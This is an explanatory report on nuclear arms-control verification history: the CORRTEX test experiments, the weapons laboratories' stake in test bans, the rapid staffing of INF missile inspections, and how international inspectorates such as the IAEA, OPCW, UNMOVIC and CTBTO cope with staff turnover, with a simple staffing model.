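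In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom combined two seismic estimates of the Kazakhstan explosion's yield and got 113 kilotons, very close to the results from the site. They gave an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at 68% confidence. At the 95% level that governments used, the factor is about 1.6, which is what the formula predicts for two methods.

On the day of the second explosion, the White House declared that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiments had shown that CORRTEX worked, but not that it was better than well-calibrated seismology. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded earlier that year that it would not be significantly better. According to *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, the remote seismic methods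 then in use were not accurate enough for the treaty. Both conclusions could be right, because those methods lacked calibration. Seismologists needed Soviet explosions of known yield to calibrate them, and the joint experiment had produced one. Van Der Vink and Paine report that the US government then refused to publish the official yield, although the Soviet side had agreed to its release.

The experiment cleared the way for ratification. Negotiators completed new verification terms, and the Senate gave its unanimous consent on 25 September 1990, sixteen years after Nixon signed the treaty. It entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, so American crews never measured a Soviet explosion under the ratified treaty.

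The personal contacts proved more useful than the procedures. Mikhailov said at the time that the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, traced later joint work on controlling nuclear materials partly to the experiment. *Back to the Future* (Mayhew, 2021) calls it the first official cooperation between the two countries' laboratories on verifying a nuclear treaty. Much of this history comes from people who took part and are proud of it, but the programmes of the 1990s support their account. According to the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, American and Russian weapons scientists were eager to work together and pressed their governments to remove obstacles.

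The same article describes problems caused by the laboratories' independence. In a programme created in 1994 to find civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists, the American laboratories quarrelled over projects and ignored requests from headquarters for better records. Outside reviewers criticised the programme for spending more on American laboratory experts than on Russian ones.

### An interest in the answer

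CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because somebody has to drill the second hole before the explosion. This limitation mattered a great deal to supporters of a complete test ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that opponents of further limits regarded it as a virtue, because testing could continue while time was spent on a technique that would be useless under a complete ban.

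The laboratories' own interest had become apparent ten years earlier. President Carter took office wanting a complete ban on nuclear tests, but by the spring of 1978 the military chiefs and the weapons laboratories were questioning whether warheads would stay reliable without them. Carter backed away from a permanent treaty and settled for a five-year one (Burr 2010, *Government Officials Since Eisenhower Have Seen Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban as Vital*).

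Minutes of two White House meetings show that officials cited the laboratories' needs when they debated a test ban. On 2 May, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, General David Jones said the chiefs opposed a ban partly because the laboratory directors could not maintain confidence in the stockpile without testing. Harold Brown, the physicist who had asked for 650 control posts in 1958, had since directed Livermore and was now Defense Secretary. He favoured announcing in advance that tests would resume when the treaty expired, partly because this would make it easier to keep laboratory staff. The participants agreed that tiny nuclear experiments, equivalent to a few pounds or tons of explosive, would help maintain the laboratories.

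On 12 June Schlesinger, by then Energy Secretary, raised the same concern. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, he argued that without kiloton-sized tests, the country's ability to retain its capabilities would depend on whether the ban lasted three years or five. The need to keep experts employed had given the government people who could verify the treaty, but it had also become an argument against the treaty.

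That summer Schlesinger took Agnew and Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, to see the president for almost two hours. Agnew later told Mulkin he had no doubt that he and Batzel "turned Carter around", citing the number of enemies they made. But the directors were one cause among several. Carter had already retreated from a permanent ban, the chiefs were against him, many in Congress were sceptical, and relations with Moscow soon collapsed. The directors were still an important cause, because the chiefs had based part of their case on the directors' opinion.

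Agnew had set out his reasoning in an April 1977 letter to Congressman Jack Kemp, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted. He wrote that the most significant reason to continue testing was to maintain the ability to design and develop weapons. He conceded that secret Soviet tests below five or ten kilotons would have relatively little military importance. He also expected that the stockpile could last at least ten years without nuclear tests, given ample money, unrestricted materials and other kinds of testing. Carter's proposed treaty would last five years, which was tolerable by Agnew's own technical estimates, so his objection was mostly about the future of weapons design.

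Kincade observed in *Banning nuclear tests* that the debate's emphasis had moved from whether anyone could verify a ban to whether American weapons would remain reliable. This favoured the laboratories because few people outside them knew enough about secret warhead designs to dispute a claim about reliability, whereas any competent seismologist could dispute one about detecting explosions.

### How the laboratories answered

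The laboratories said that they carried out national policy rather than made it, and that they gave presidents scientific facts. Agnew added that national laboratory staff had credibility because everyone knew they had nothing personal to gain. He was right that they owned no shares and their laboratories earned no fee, but they did have jobs to lose. At Los Alamos, 6,000 of the town's 20,000 people worked at the laboratory, and losing a job there could mean leaving town.

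They had better arguments. Michael May, a former director of Livermore, told the Federation of American Scientists that a test ban would create doubts about nuclear forces that neither side could yet give up. He presented opposing it as a painful necessity. The article opposing DeWitt's in *Physics Today* pointed out that the people who vouch for the stockpile must test their judgement against real explosions, or confidence in them will justifiably fade. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who supported a ban, accepted in Senate testimony in 1977 that the laboratories would decline without tests, but said that Soviet laboratories would suffer at least as much and that weakening both was part of the purpose of arms control.

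The laboratories' record in assessing Soviet compliance also counts in their favour. May wrote in 1982 that classified studies had found no evidence of Soviet cheating on the 150-kiloton limit, although a finding of cheating would have helped the case for more testing. DeWitt, a critic of his employer's policy, called his colleagues honest and blamed the accusations of cheating on officials in Washington. The conflict of interest seems to have affected the measurements laboratory scientists reported less than their judgement of how much risk the country should accept. Van der Vink and Paine are harsher, saying that the institutions deciding whether treaties could be verified themselves opposed further limits. Both authors had their own interests, since Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a ban and van der Vink for a consortium that ran seismic stations.

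### People who could check the laboratories

Some of the most effective critics came from inside the laboratories. In August 1978 Bradbury, Mark and Richard Garwin, a long-standing Los Alamos consultant, wrote to Carter that inspection and repair could keep the existing stockpile working without nuclear tests. They said that problems found by inspection had almost never needed a nuclear test to resolve. Batzel publicly took the opposite view the next month. Carter, who had no weapons expertise of his own, now had contradictory advice from people who had all seen the secret designs.

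Garwin was also a member of JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances who advise the US government. Its members can examine classified evidence without depending on a weapons laboratory for their careers. Burr notes that a later JASON report found that warheads could last for decades with proper care, a conclusion that supporters of a test ban have used ever since. However, the group relies on the laboratories for much of its data, and the government decides which questions to ask it.

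The University of California, which managed the laboratories, might have provided another check. In February 1982 the Livermore physicist Ray Kidder asked a university advisory committee to examine whether reliability required testing. After months of prodding, he learned that the university would not authorise the study. According to Kidder's *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, six members of Congress later asked Batzel to release him to do the study himself. He concluded that existing designs were robust enough for factories to remake them without explosive tests.

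University seismologists had more success, because their evidence was public. Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued in 1982 that with 15 unmanned stations inside the Soviet Union, the largest explosion anyone could hide in a cavity was two or three kilotons. Nordyke replied from Livermore that a cavity could make a ten-kiloton test look like a 0.2-kiloton one. The two sides still disagreed, but about much smaller explosions than in the late 1950s, when weapons scientists had warned of hidden tests of 300 kilotons.

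The seismologists needed instruments near the Soviet test site to calibrate their methods, and governments had failed to put them there. American negotiators had proposed a station in the Russian city of Obninsk in 1979, but withdrew the offer after the invasion of Afghanistan because of controls on exporting the equipment. In May 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Scientists then set up three temporary stations around the test site in Kazakhstan.

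The Soviet Union had suspended testing, so at first the stations had no Soviet explosions to record. Seismologists could still use them to learn how local rock carried seismic waves, and their installation proved that Moscow would admit American instruments. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more. The White House refused, while a Defense Department official complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. In April 1988 a university consortium went ahead in partnership with the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy, and planned a network of about 20 stations.

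None of these critics could have replaced the laboratories. The private group could place seismometers but could not have judged a warhead's reliability or run a cable beside a live bomb. But the critics needed far fewer people than the laboratories, and at modest cost they made it harder for any one institution to settle a question on its own.

### Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain put more of the work under one employer, the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston. Its director, William Penney, led the British scientists at Geneva in 1958, and it has had its own seismologists since the 1960s. Private contractors managed it from 1993 until the Ministry of Defence took it back in 2021. In 2009 Doyle and Meek judged that only Britain's government had both committed to more research on verifying warhead reductions and offered its weapons establishment as a partner. Because Britain has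 only one such establishment, a minister who doubts its advice cannot consult a rival British laboratory.

The Soviet Union, like the United States, had two competing design institutes, VNIIEF at Arzamas-16 and VNIITF at Snezhinsk, both in closed cities. Their scientists also had an interest in continued testing. Van Der Vink and Paine speculate that these scientists, like some Americans, welcomed CORRTEX as a way to relieve pressure for a complete ban. But a Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that Moscow had gone along with the American method to avoid offending Washington while seeking agreements on larger cuts in nuclear and conventional forces.

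## How were missile inspectors recruited and trained in five months?

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy 2,692 ground-launched missiles within three years and let each side inspect the other's bases. For the inspections, the American government mainly needed people who could recognise a missile, speak Russian and stay calm on a Soviet base, and very few weapons physicists. It already employed plenty of suitable people, but they all had other jobs when the treaty was signed.

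A task force of ten under Brigadier General Eugene Daniel had started planning an inspection agency about a week earlier. As Harahan recounts in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the agency's official history, the most pressing question was which department should run it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency knew the subject but had 188 employees and a budget of $29 million. The Defense Department had 3.3 million people and a budget of $293 billion. Daniel's group concluded that if the arms control agency ran inspections, it would probably have to borrow Defense staff for up to three years. The military chiefs were also uneasy about Soviet inspectors on their bases. The White House put the new On-Site Inspection Agency in the Defense Department, over objections from arms control and State Department officials. The inspection agency's deputy directors came from the arms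 control agency, the State Department and the FBI.

Harahan reports that, by early estimates, the agency would need to recruit and train up to 400 people and spend more than $120 million a year.

### Choosing the inspectors

Brigadier General Roland Lajoie became the agency's director on 1 February 1988. He spoke Russian and French, had been Army attaché in Moscow, and had led the American liaison mission in East Germany, whose officers were allowed to observe military movements there. A week later about 40 people, nearly all of them military, reported to a vacant office at Coast Guard headquarters in Washington. Some experts expected the treaty to take effect by 1 April and inspections to begin a month later. The Senate did not approve it until 27 May, so the agency had two more months than it had expected.

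The treaty let each side list up to 200 inspectors and send up to ten to most sites, so Lajoie formed twenty teams of ten. He started with the team chiefs and interviewed each one himself. Most had at least 15 years of service, an advanced degree, good Russian and experience commanding small units. They then helped test and select their deputies, linguists and specialists.

Because a team inside the Soviet Union would be out of contact with Washington, Lajoie let its chief settle questions about the treaty on the spot, begin and end the inspection within the treaty's time limits, and sign the official report. He told Harahan that there had been no time for a full training programme or detailed guidance. "Mostly, I wanted somebody whose judgment I could trust," he said.

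Lajoie described a typical team in *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave about a year after the treaty took effect. The deputy was usually a civilian who knew the Soviet Union. The team also had two military linguists, along with analysts and technical specialists from various government agencies. He thought the team chief mattered more than someone who had spent a dozen years studying the SS-20, the banned Soviet missile that particularly concerned the Americans.

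Each team also had young officers and sergeants from the American units that operated Pershing and cruise missiles. The treaty was abolishing those missiles, so the agency could recruit from units that were about to disband. Those units had a total of 15,559 military posts in June 1988, according to figures in *INF Treaty* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

By mid-March the agency had identified 200 inspectors, along with 50 escorts to accompany Soviet inspectors at American sites. Most of them took an initial course taught by treaty negotiators, Soviet specialists and senior officials, and the linguists also took an intensive Russian course. But the agency was short of support and logistics staff, and one naval officer's job was to get the armed services to release more people. Staff normally worked 60 to 70 hours a week.

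### Practice inspections

Lajoie wanted full rehearsals at all 31 American missile sites, starting on 7 April. His director of operations and the head of the escort division recommended a delay, partly because several team chiefs were unavailable. Lajoie refused, and the rehearsals began on time at Greenham Common, a cruise missile base in England.

In the rehearsals, the teams used real site diagrams and followed the treaty's procedures. Inspectors spoke Russian, made requests only through the escort chiefs and linguists, and usually went over the whole site twice. After about six weeks, nearly all the inspectors and escorts had taken part in at least one rehearsal, except for those who would keep continuous watch at a Soviet factory. Several thousand people from the missile units also took part and learned what it was like to have inspectors on a base.

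The rehearsals exposed problems while they were still easy to fix. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* reported that Lajoie complained to a reporter in late May that security staff at American sites had stood too close to the visitors and given the wrong impression. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, a senior escort, said afterwards that making mistakes at that stage had been in the country's interest.

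The practice did less to calm people's nerves. Tamara Suwalow McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist, still worried after two rehearsals that she would not know the technical terms. She told Harahan that her preparation was adequate, partly because there were fewer such terms than she had feared. She took part in 34 inspections over the next two years.

That spring, Lajoie and his Soviet counterpart, General Vladimir Medvedev, settled more than a hundred practical matters in three week-long meetings. They agreed on aircraft refuelling, identical measuring equipment for both sides, and whether an inspector could carry a flashlight.

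### The first inspections

The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and inspections began thirty days later. Harahan writes that Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley led the first team, which included Lajoie, into the Soviet Union on 1 July. For the next 60 days both countries checked the declared inventory of missiles and equipment, spending up to 24 hours at each site. American teams carried out 114 of these baseline inspections and Soviet teams 31, recording 7,681 items in total. According to Harahan's encyclopedia entry on the agency, there were more than 230 inspections of all kinds in the first year.

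The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives running totals up to June 1994:

| Type of visit | American inspections | Soviet and Russian inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: checking the declared inventory | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination: watching the destruction of missiles | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout: confirming that a site had stopped INF work | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice: rechecking a site | 105 | 105 |
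| Total | 459 | 275 |

Each baseline figure is three higher than Harahan's. The agency also counted 290 inspections for its continuous watch at the Soviet factory, which brought the American total to 749. By May 1991 inspectors had watched the destruction of all 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles.

### The Soviet inspectors

Moscow found its inspectors in much the same way as Washington. Medvedev, who had served on the General Staff and helped to prepare the treaty documents in Geneva, directed the Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The American centre of the same name only passed official messages between the governments, but the Soviet one also provided inspectors and escorts. Medvedev told the newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that his people were mainly long-serving missile officers, plus some young translators, with an average age of a little over 40. The Soviet side also held practice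 inspections.

The Soviet Union had to open about 130 sites and the United States 31, so Medvedev had more hosting to do. On the day of Lajoie's talk, 87 Americans were inspecting in the Soviet Union and 41 of Medvedev's people were at American bases.

Soviet inspectors also monitored traffic outside a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. For more than a year, the inspectors checked them by eye and used a tape measure and a fixed rod for the larger loads. They had the right to install an X-ray machine but chose not to.

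### Why five months was enough

Both governments mobilised existing skills by giving a new task to people who already had them. Creating a skill takes much longer, which lengthens the time to competence, meaning how long a new recruit needs before doing the job without supervision. An officer with good Russian and 15 years of service could learn the inspection rules in a few months, but no government could have trained such an officer from scratch in the time available.

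The armed forces supplied transport and training as well as people. Leasing aircraft would have cost over $50 million a year, so the Air Force flew the teams. Its bases in West Germany and Japan served as staging posts, and the Defense Intelligence College organised the training courses.

The job was also fairly simple. Missiles are big, and Lajoie said most of the checking was "not complicated". In the first weeks, a team under Commander John Williams measured a randomly chosen missile of each Soviet type, along with its launcher and other equipment. Inspectors who came later compared what they found with those measurements, so they could identify a missile with a tape measure and did not need to be missile engineers.

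The treaty already contained much of the planning. It listed the sites and the number of missiles at each, limited the size of inspection teams, set deadlines and described how to destroy every type of missile. David Olson, the agency's director of inspections, told his staff to memorise it. The treaty also left the hardest questions to others. Inspectors visited only declared sites and sent their findings to Washington, where other officials judged compliance. The search for hidden missiles depended on satellites and other national technical means, which Lajoie called "by far the more crucial capability".

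Soviet cooperation helped a great deal. McKenna was surprised at how far her hosts went to show the inspectors everything. In the first summer, hastily assembled teams proved they could confirm accurate declarations, but they did not face a host trying to hide something.

A government could staff AI inspections in five months only if it already employed enough people who understood data centres and models, and if negotiators had chosen something for them to inspect that was almost as easy to recognise as a missile.

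### Harder work at Votkinsk

Recognising a missile was much harder at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Its factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres, according to Harahan. American officials worried that the factory might ship an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister.

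Up to 30 Americans could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter around the clock, but they could not enter the plant. Daniel had been told to keep the agency small, so he had recommended using contractors to run the equipment. In June 1988 Hughes Technical Services won a $1.8 million contract to provide up to 23 of the 30. Regular inspection teams filled in until Hughes staff began arriving in mid-August. According to Harahan, the Hughes staff included electronics technicians, civil engineers, linguists, data specialists, physician assistants and chefs. They had finished their initial training on site by mid-September.

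The equipment took far longer. Inspectors could measure every canister from the outside and have a canister opened eight times a year, but Lajoie said it was hard to see past the missile's third stage. The United States therefore wanted to X-ray every railcar that carried a missile, using a machine called CargoScan. *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*, by Sandia National Laboratories, records that a test site at Sandia, the weapons engineering laboratory, served as the prototype for the inspection gate. A contractor supporting the Air Force at Sandia helped develop and test the X-ray system. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes a later cargo scanner at the port of Tacoma as a direct descendant of that system.

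By June 1989 the Americans had cameras, traffic gates and infrared sensors that recorded the outline of each vehicle, but CargoScan was not yet working. Soviet officials had not approved its technical documents, Soviet engineers had not finished its buildings, and the Americans still had to ship and test it.

The Americans declared the X-ray machine ready in February 1990, but the Soviet side disagreed. Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls the dispute in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015). Soviet officials worried that powerful X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and that the images might reveal details of its design. When a railcar carrying a missile came out on 1 March, they refused to let the Americans scan it. The railcar stayed in an inspection building for more than a week while both sides watched it.

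On 9 March the Americans asked for the canister to be opened and saw what appeared to be an SS-25. The railcar then left without being scanned, and two more followed the same day. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both governments spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes to the procedures. Inspectors were scanning railcars by the end of the month.

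By then the agency was 26 months old, and engineers had already been developing the machine when it opened. Lifflander attributes the delay to technical complexity and long bargaining over the details, and neither his account nor Harahan's indicates a shortage of inspectors. Inspectors at Votkinsk could not see the missile, and the treaty had authorised an imaging device without fully settling how to operate it. Two of the conditions that had made the work easy elsewhere were therefore missing, so the slow start at Votkinsk supports the explanation for the speed at other sites. Experienced people could staff a gate within weeks, but a new method of imaging the inside of a canister also required engineering, testing and the other side's consent.

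### Growth and merger

New treaties soon gave the agency more to do. Its staff grew from 241 at the end of 1990 to 517 a year later, according to Willford's *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (1997). Much of the increase was for the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had six official languages and required many inspections. The agency's European office grew from 20 people to 120. This time inspectors had a year to prepare, and they held about a hundred rehearsals before the treaty took provisional effect in July 1992. The agency had 760 staff by 1994, according to Harahan's encyclopedia entry, and more than 840 by the end of 1996, according to Willford.

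The same people could do other jobs between inspections. In early 1992 General Colin Powell chose the agency to coordinate deliveries of American food and medicine across the former Soviet Union, because it had many Russian linguists and knew how to work there. Military postings are temporary, as are many international inspectors' contracts, but some officers returned repeatedly. Mark Dues helped plan the Votkinsk operation in spring 1988 and commanded the site four times between December 1989 and February 1991.

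In October 1998 the Defense Department merged the agency into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The merger also included the successor to the Defense Nuclear Agency, where some officials had wanted to put the inspectors ten years earlier. Inspection became one task of a larger organisation that also studied the effects of nuclear weapons and helped dismantle former Soviet ones.

The Washington Times (2009) reported that Americans continued to monitor Votkinsk under START I and were due to leave on 5 December 2009. Inspectors used radiation detectors from the INF inspections for even longer, under START I and then New START, according to Sandia National Laboratories. New START inspections have since ended.

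## How do international inspectorates cope with constant turnover?

The officers who inspected Soviet missile bases for the United States had military careers to go back to, but an international inspectorate has no parent organisation to lend it people and take them back. It recruits specialists from dozens of countries, usually for a few years at a time, then has to replace them. Staff leave through retirement, resignation, dismissal or expired contracts, and much of this attrition is deliberate, because member states chose short service partly to keep posts opening for other countries' nationals.

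Four organisations have dealt with turnover in different ways. The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has verified the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. The United Nations ran two inspectorates for Iraq, UNSCOM from 1991 and its successor UNMOVIC from 1999. The test-ban treaty organisation (CTBTO) runs the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty and trains inspectors for when the treaty enters into force.

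| Body | People | Length of service | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards department | About 870 staff, including 275 regular inspectors | Three-year contracts, often extended to five or seven years | Its own staff |
| OPCW | About 100 inspectors | Seven years at most, with exceptions | Its own staff, including some it has rehired |
| UNMOVIC (closed in 2007) | 58 core professionals and 230 outside experts in May 2002 | Inspectors in Iraq were rotating after about three months | Core staff and outside experts |
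| CTBTO | 325 staff, plus 140 trained outsiders and 96 trainees | Seven years at most for staff | Mostly outsiders whom states nominate |

### The IAEA's training

The IAEA Bulletin reports 870 staff and 275 inspectors in the agency's Department of Safeguards, which started with eight people in 1957. Slides from an IAEA training course list 246 inspectors in the department's operations divisions at the end of 2008, when the department was responsible for 1,131 facilities and other locations. The number of facilities and locations has since passed 1,300, so the number of inspectors and their workload have grown at about the same rate.

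An IAEA notice for a *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025) offered a 36-month contract. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2010) that the agency could extend such contracts to five or seven years, and beyond that only in limited cases. He wanted the agency to reconsider this policy and its salaries so that it could attract and keep the specialists it needed.

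Recruits arrive with very different education and experience, so the IAEA puts them all through the same introductory course. The course lasts ten weeks according to one IAEA description and three intensive months according to the IAEA Bulletin (2010). In the Bulletin's account, it ended with an exam on topics such as the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to a state's information and sites. The new inspectors then left for their first inspections.

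New inspectors also have to learn to measure nuclear material, and the IAEA depends on Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, to teach them. Since 1980 it has required every new inspector to take a two-week course there within the first year (Summerscales, 2026, *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program*). The course teaches nondestructive assay, which is identifying and measuring material from the radiation it gives off, without damaging the sample. More than 1,000 IAEA inspectors have attended courses at Los Alamos.

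*Experts training experts* (Gibson 2026) describes classes of about 10 to 25 people at Los Alamos, and an optional two-week advanced course for inspectors who may already have spent several years in the field. In one exercise, trainees get a closed container that may or may not hold plutonium. They record its gamma-ray spectrum, the pattern of energies in its radiation, and use it to identify the radioactive substances inside. Los Alamos has uranium of every grade, as well as plutonium, in a building where foreigners can start work at 8:30 without hours of security checks. The instructors include people who developed the instruments, so trainees can pick up some of their tacit knowledge along with the procedures.

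The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that the agency's regular budget pays for inspections, but new methods and equipment depend heavily on voluntary help. It lists 24 support programmes, run by 23 states and the European Commission, which provide money, research, equipment, places to train and secondees (specialists lent by their employers for a fixed time). The agency calls these secondees cost-free experts because their governments pay for them. In the same document, the agency asks for help with training inspectors to measure spent fuel inside facilities, with expertise on the centrifuge plants that enrich uranium, and with preserving knowledge when staff leave.

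### The seven-year limit at the OPCW

The OPCW has a stricter rule. A professional may serve no more than seven years in total, according to a vacancy notice that offers a two-year contract with six months' probation. The OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) explains that the limit covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services. It does not apply to support staff.

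The OPCW officially limits how long staff can serve because it is a "non-career organisation". In practice, the limit stops any group of officials from holding the same posts for decades and regularly gives other countries a chance to fill them. Under the convention, the organisation must put competence first when hiring, but also recruit from as many regions as it can.

In December 2014, OPCW member states began making exceptions to the tenure limit by allowing the director-general to rehire former inspectors (OPCW, 2022). The OPCW (2019) called rehiring "a critical requirement to ensure continuity" among inspectors. It later accepted that the limit might be restricting how well its staff could do their work (OPCW, 2023).

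Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) go further in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, saying the limit already causes a brain drain. The figure of about 100 inspectors also comes from their paper. None of these sources measures the loss, for example by counting inspection mistakes or vacant posts. The member states' statements are still good evidence, because many of the governments that approved them also wanted to keep the limit.

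Inspectorates are especially likely to lose skills that their inspectors rarely or never use. The OPCW (2025) reported that no state had requested a challenge inspection of a suspected site since the convention took effect in 1997, a period of four full seven-year terms. Inspectors can practise such inspections in exercises, but they cannot learn from a colleague who has done one for the OPCW.

The organisation now has three main ways around the limit:

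- It can rehire a former inspector for up to three years. One OPCW notice asks for at least six years' earlier service as an inspector and a break before the new contract. Under another, *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, the returning inspectors have specific duties in coaching and passing on knowledge.
- Since November 2023 the director-general has been able to extend contracts by one year at a time, up to three years beyond the limit, for no more than ten people at once.
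- Since March 2025 former staff have been able to compete for certain posts and serve a second term of seven years. The OPCW (2025) limited this to 20 people at a time. They should normally have been away for three years, and nobody can return in this way twice.

Delegations took some time to agree on the last exception, rehiring. Ambassadors from New Zealand and Panama held five meetings on the limit in autumn 2023. The vast majority of delegations supported modest changes, but some opposed rehiring because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions. Their concern was reasonable, since only people who had already held posts would be eligible to return. The ambassadors therefore dropped rehiring and kept only the extensions. New Zealand and Mexico proposed rehiring again a year later, and the OPCW's Executive Council approved it with the cap of 20 and a review in 2027.

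### Trained outsiders

Another solution is to train many more people than the inspectorate employs. UNMOVIC turned to this after its predecessor, UNSCOM, had trouble with staff seconded by governments. UNSCOM had relied heavily on them, and in January 1999 American officials told newspapers that US spies had worked undercover on its teams. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC that December. UNMOVIC recruited its own people, which was slow and took a lot of work. Its *Fourth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) noted that UNMOVIC now had to do the recruiting and training that governments had previously done.

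UNMOVIC had time to train inspectors because Iraq was refusing to admit them. It kept a small headquarters staff in New York and trained outsiders in month-long courses. The third course, in early 2001, had 52 participants from about 24 countries. They studied UNMOVIC's legal rights, Iraq's weapons programmes and their own technical fields, along with the history, religion and culture of Iraq. Austria, Germany and Sweden provided places to practise. Afterwards, UNMOVIC put the trainees on a roster of people it could call on and sent them a newsletter to keep in touch.

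By May 2002 UNMOVIC's roster had 230 people from 44 countries, according to its *Ninth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). More than 80 of them had taken further courses, and the commission was preparing some of its headquarters staff to lead inspections.

Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002. A UN spokesman said in a briefing published by the IAEA that UNMOVIC had about 300 inspectors on its roster and expected to have 80 to 100 in Iraq by the end of the year. That gave it at least three trained people for every place, which it needed because the inspectors had other jobs and would not stay long. In late February 2003, UNMOVIC had 202 staff of all kinds in Iraq and was already rotating its inspectors, according to a report reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

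The inspectors left in March, shortly before the American-led invasion, and did not return. The roster became harder to maintain once inspections stopped. UN News' *Iraq* reported that more experts had resigned and that UNMOVIC's advisory board thought trained people, once dispersed, were "difficult to reassemble at short notice". The Security Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007. According to UN News, UNMOVIC's final report said that it had trained 350 experts from more than 50 countries and asked for practical ways to preserve their expertise.

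The CTBTO has kept a roster for longer, in even less promising conditions. Its treaty is not in force, so nobody has ever carried out a real inspection under it. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 33 staff in the inspection division and 236 people in training or on the roster, from 74 states. Courses in 2025 covered subjects such as field operations, data management and negotiating with the inspected state. That autumn, everyone on the roster lost full status until they had passed two timed tests. UNMOVIC's newsletter kept people in touch, but the tests also show what each person has forgotten.

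People on the roster also have to practise together. In 2025 Namibia agreed to host a full field exercise in 2026, after Sri Lanka withdrew. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reported plans for around 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment. The previous exercise on that scale was in 2014. A CTBTO vacancy notice limits professional staff to seven years, as the OPCW does, and says this supports staff rotation and knowledge transfer. Nearly all the staff who organised the 2014 exercise should therefore have left by 2021, five years before the next one. Consultants can fill only part of the gap, since the CTBTO lets each of them work no more than 130 days in total.

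### A simple staffing model

A little arithmetic shows how much skill turnover costs. Suppose that an inspectorate has N posts and everyone stays for exactly T years. It hires at a steady pace, so it has equal numbers of people at every stage from their first day to their last. If a recruit takes L years to become competent, the trained share of the staff is

(T − L) / T

and the inspectorate has to hire N / T people a year. With a seven-year term and a time to competence of two years, the trained share is 5/7, or 71%. An inspectorate with 200 posts would hire about 29 people a year.

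Now suppose that people can leave at any time and that the yearly exit rate, λ, is the same for newcomers and veterans. The average stay is then 1/λ years, and the inspectorate has to hire λN people a year. Of those who joined *a* years ago, a share of e^(−λa) is still there. Adding up everyone who joined more than L years ago gives a trained share of

e^(−λL)

If the average stay is two years, λ is 0.5 and an inspectorate with 200 posts has to hire 100 people a year. If new hires take one year to become competent, the trained share is e^(−0.5), or 61%.

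The first two cases differ in how people leave, how long they stay and how fast they learn, so the third row of the table keeps the average stay of seven years and the two years of learning but assumes that people leave at random.

| 200 posts | Trained staff | Hires a year | Recruits who leave before they are competent | Staff with more than ten years' service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of 7 years, 2 years to learn | 143 (71%) | 29 | None | None |
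| Average stay of 2 years, 1 year to learn | 121 (61%) | 100 | 39% | About 1 |
| Average stay of 7 years, 2 years to learn | 150 (75%) | 29 | 25% | 48 |

The trained share understates the harm done by the short average stay in the second row. The inspectorate replaces half its staff every year, and 39 of every 100 recruits leave before they can work unsupervised. Trained staff also have to do more teaching, because there are about 1.5 of them for each learner, compared with 2.5 under the fixed seven-year term.

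Comparing the first and third rows shows that the limit itself reduces the number of trained people by only seven out of 200, but removes all 48 people with more than ten years' service, who might remember how a state explained an odd entry in its declaration twelve years ago. This fits the OPCW's complaints, which have been more about continuity and expertise than numbers. If 20 of the 200 posts went to former inspectors who came back fully competent, the number of trained staff would rise only from 143 to 149. For rehiring to make much difference, returning staff would have to contribute more than ordinary trained colleagues, which is presumably why the rehired inspectors have coaching duties.

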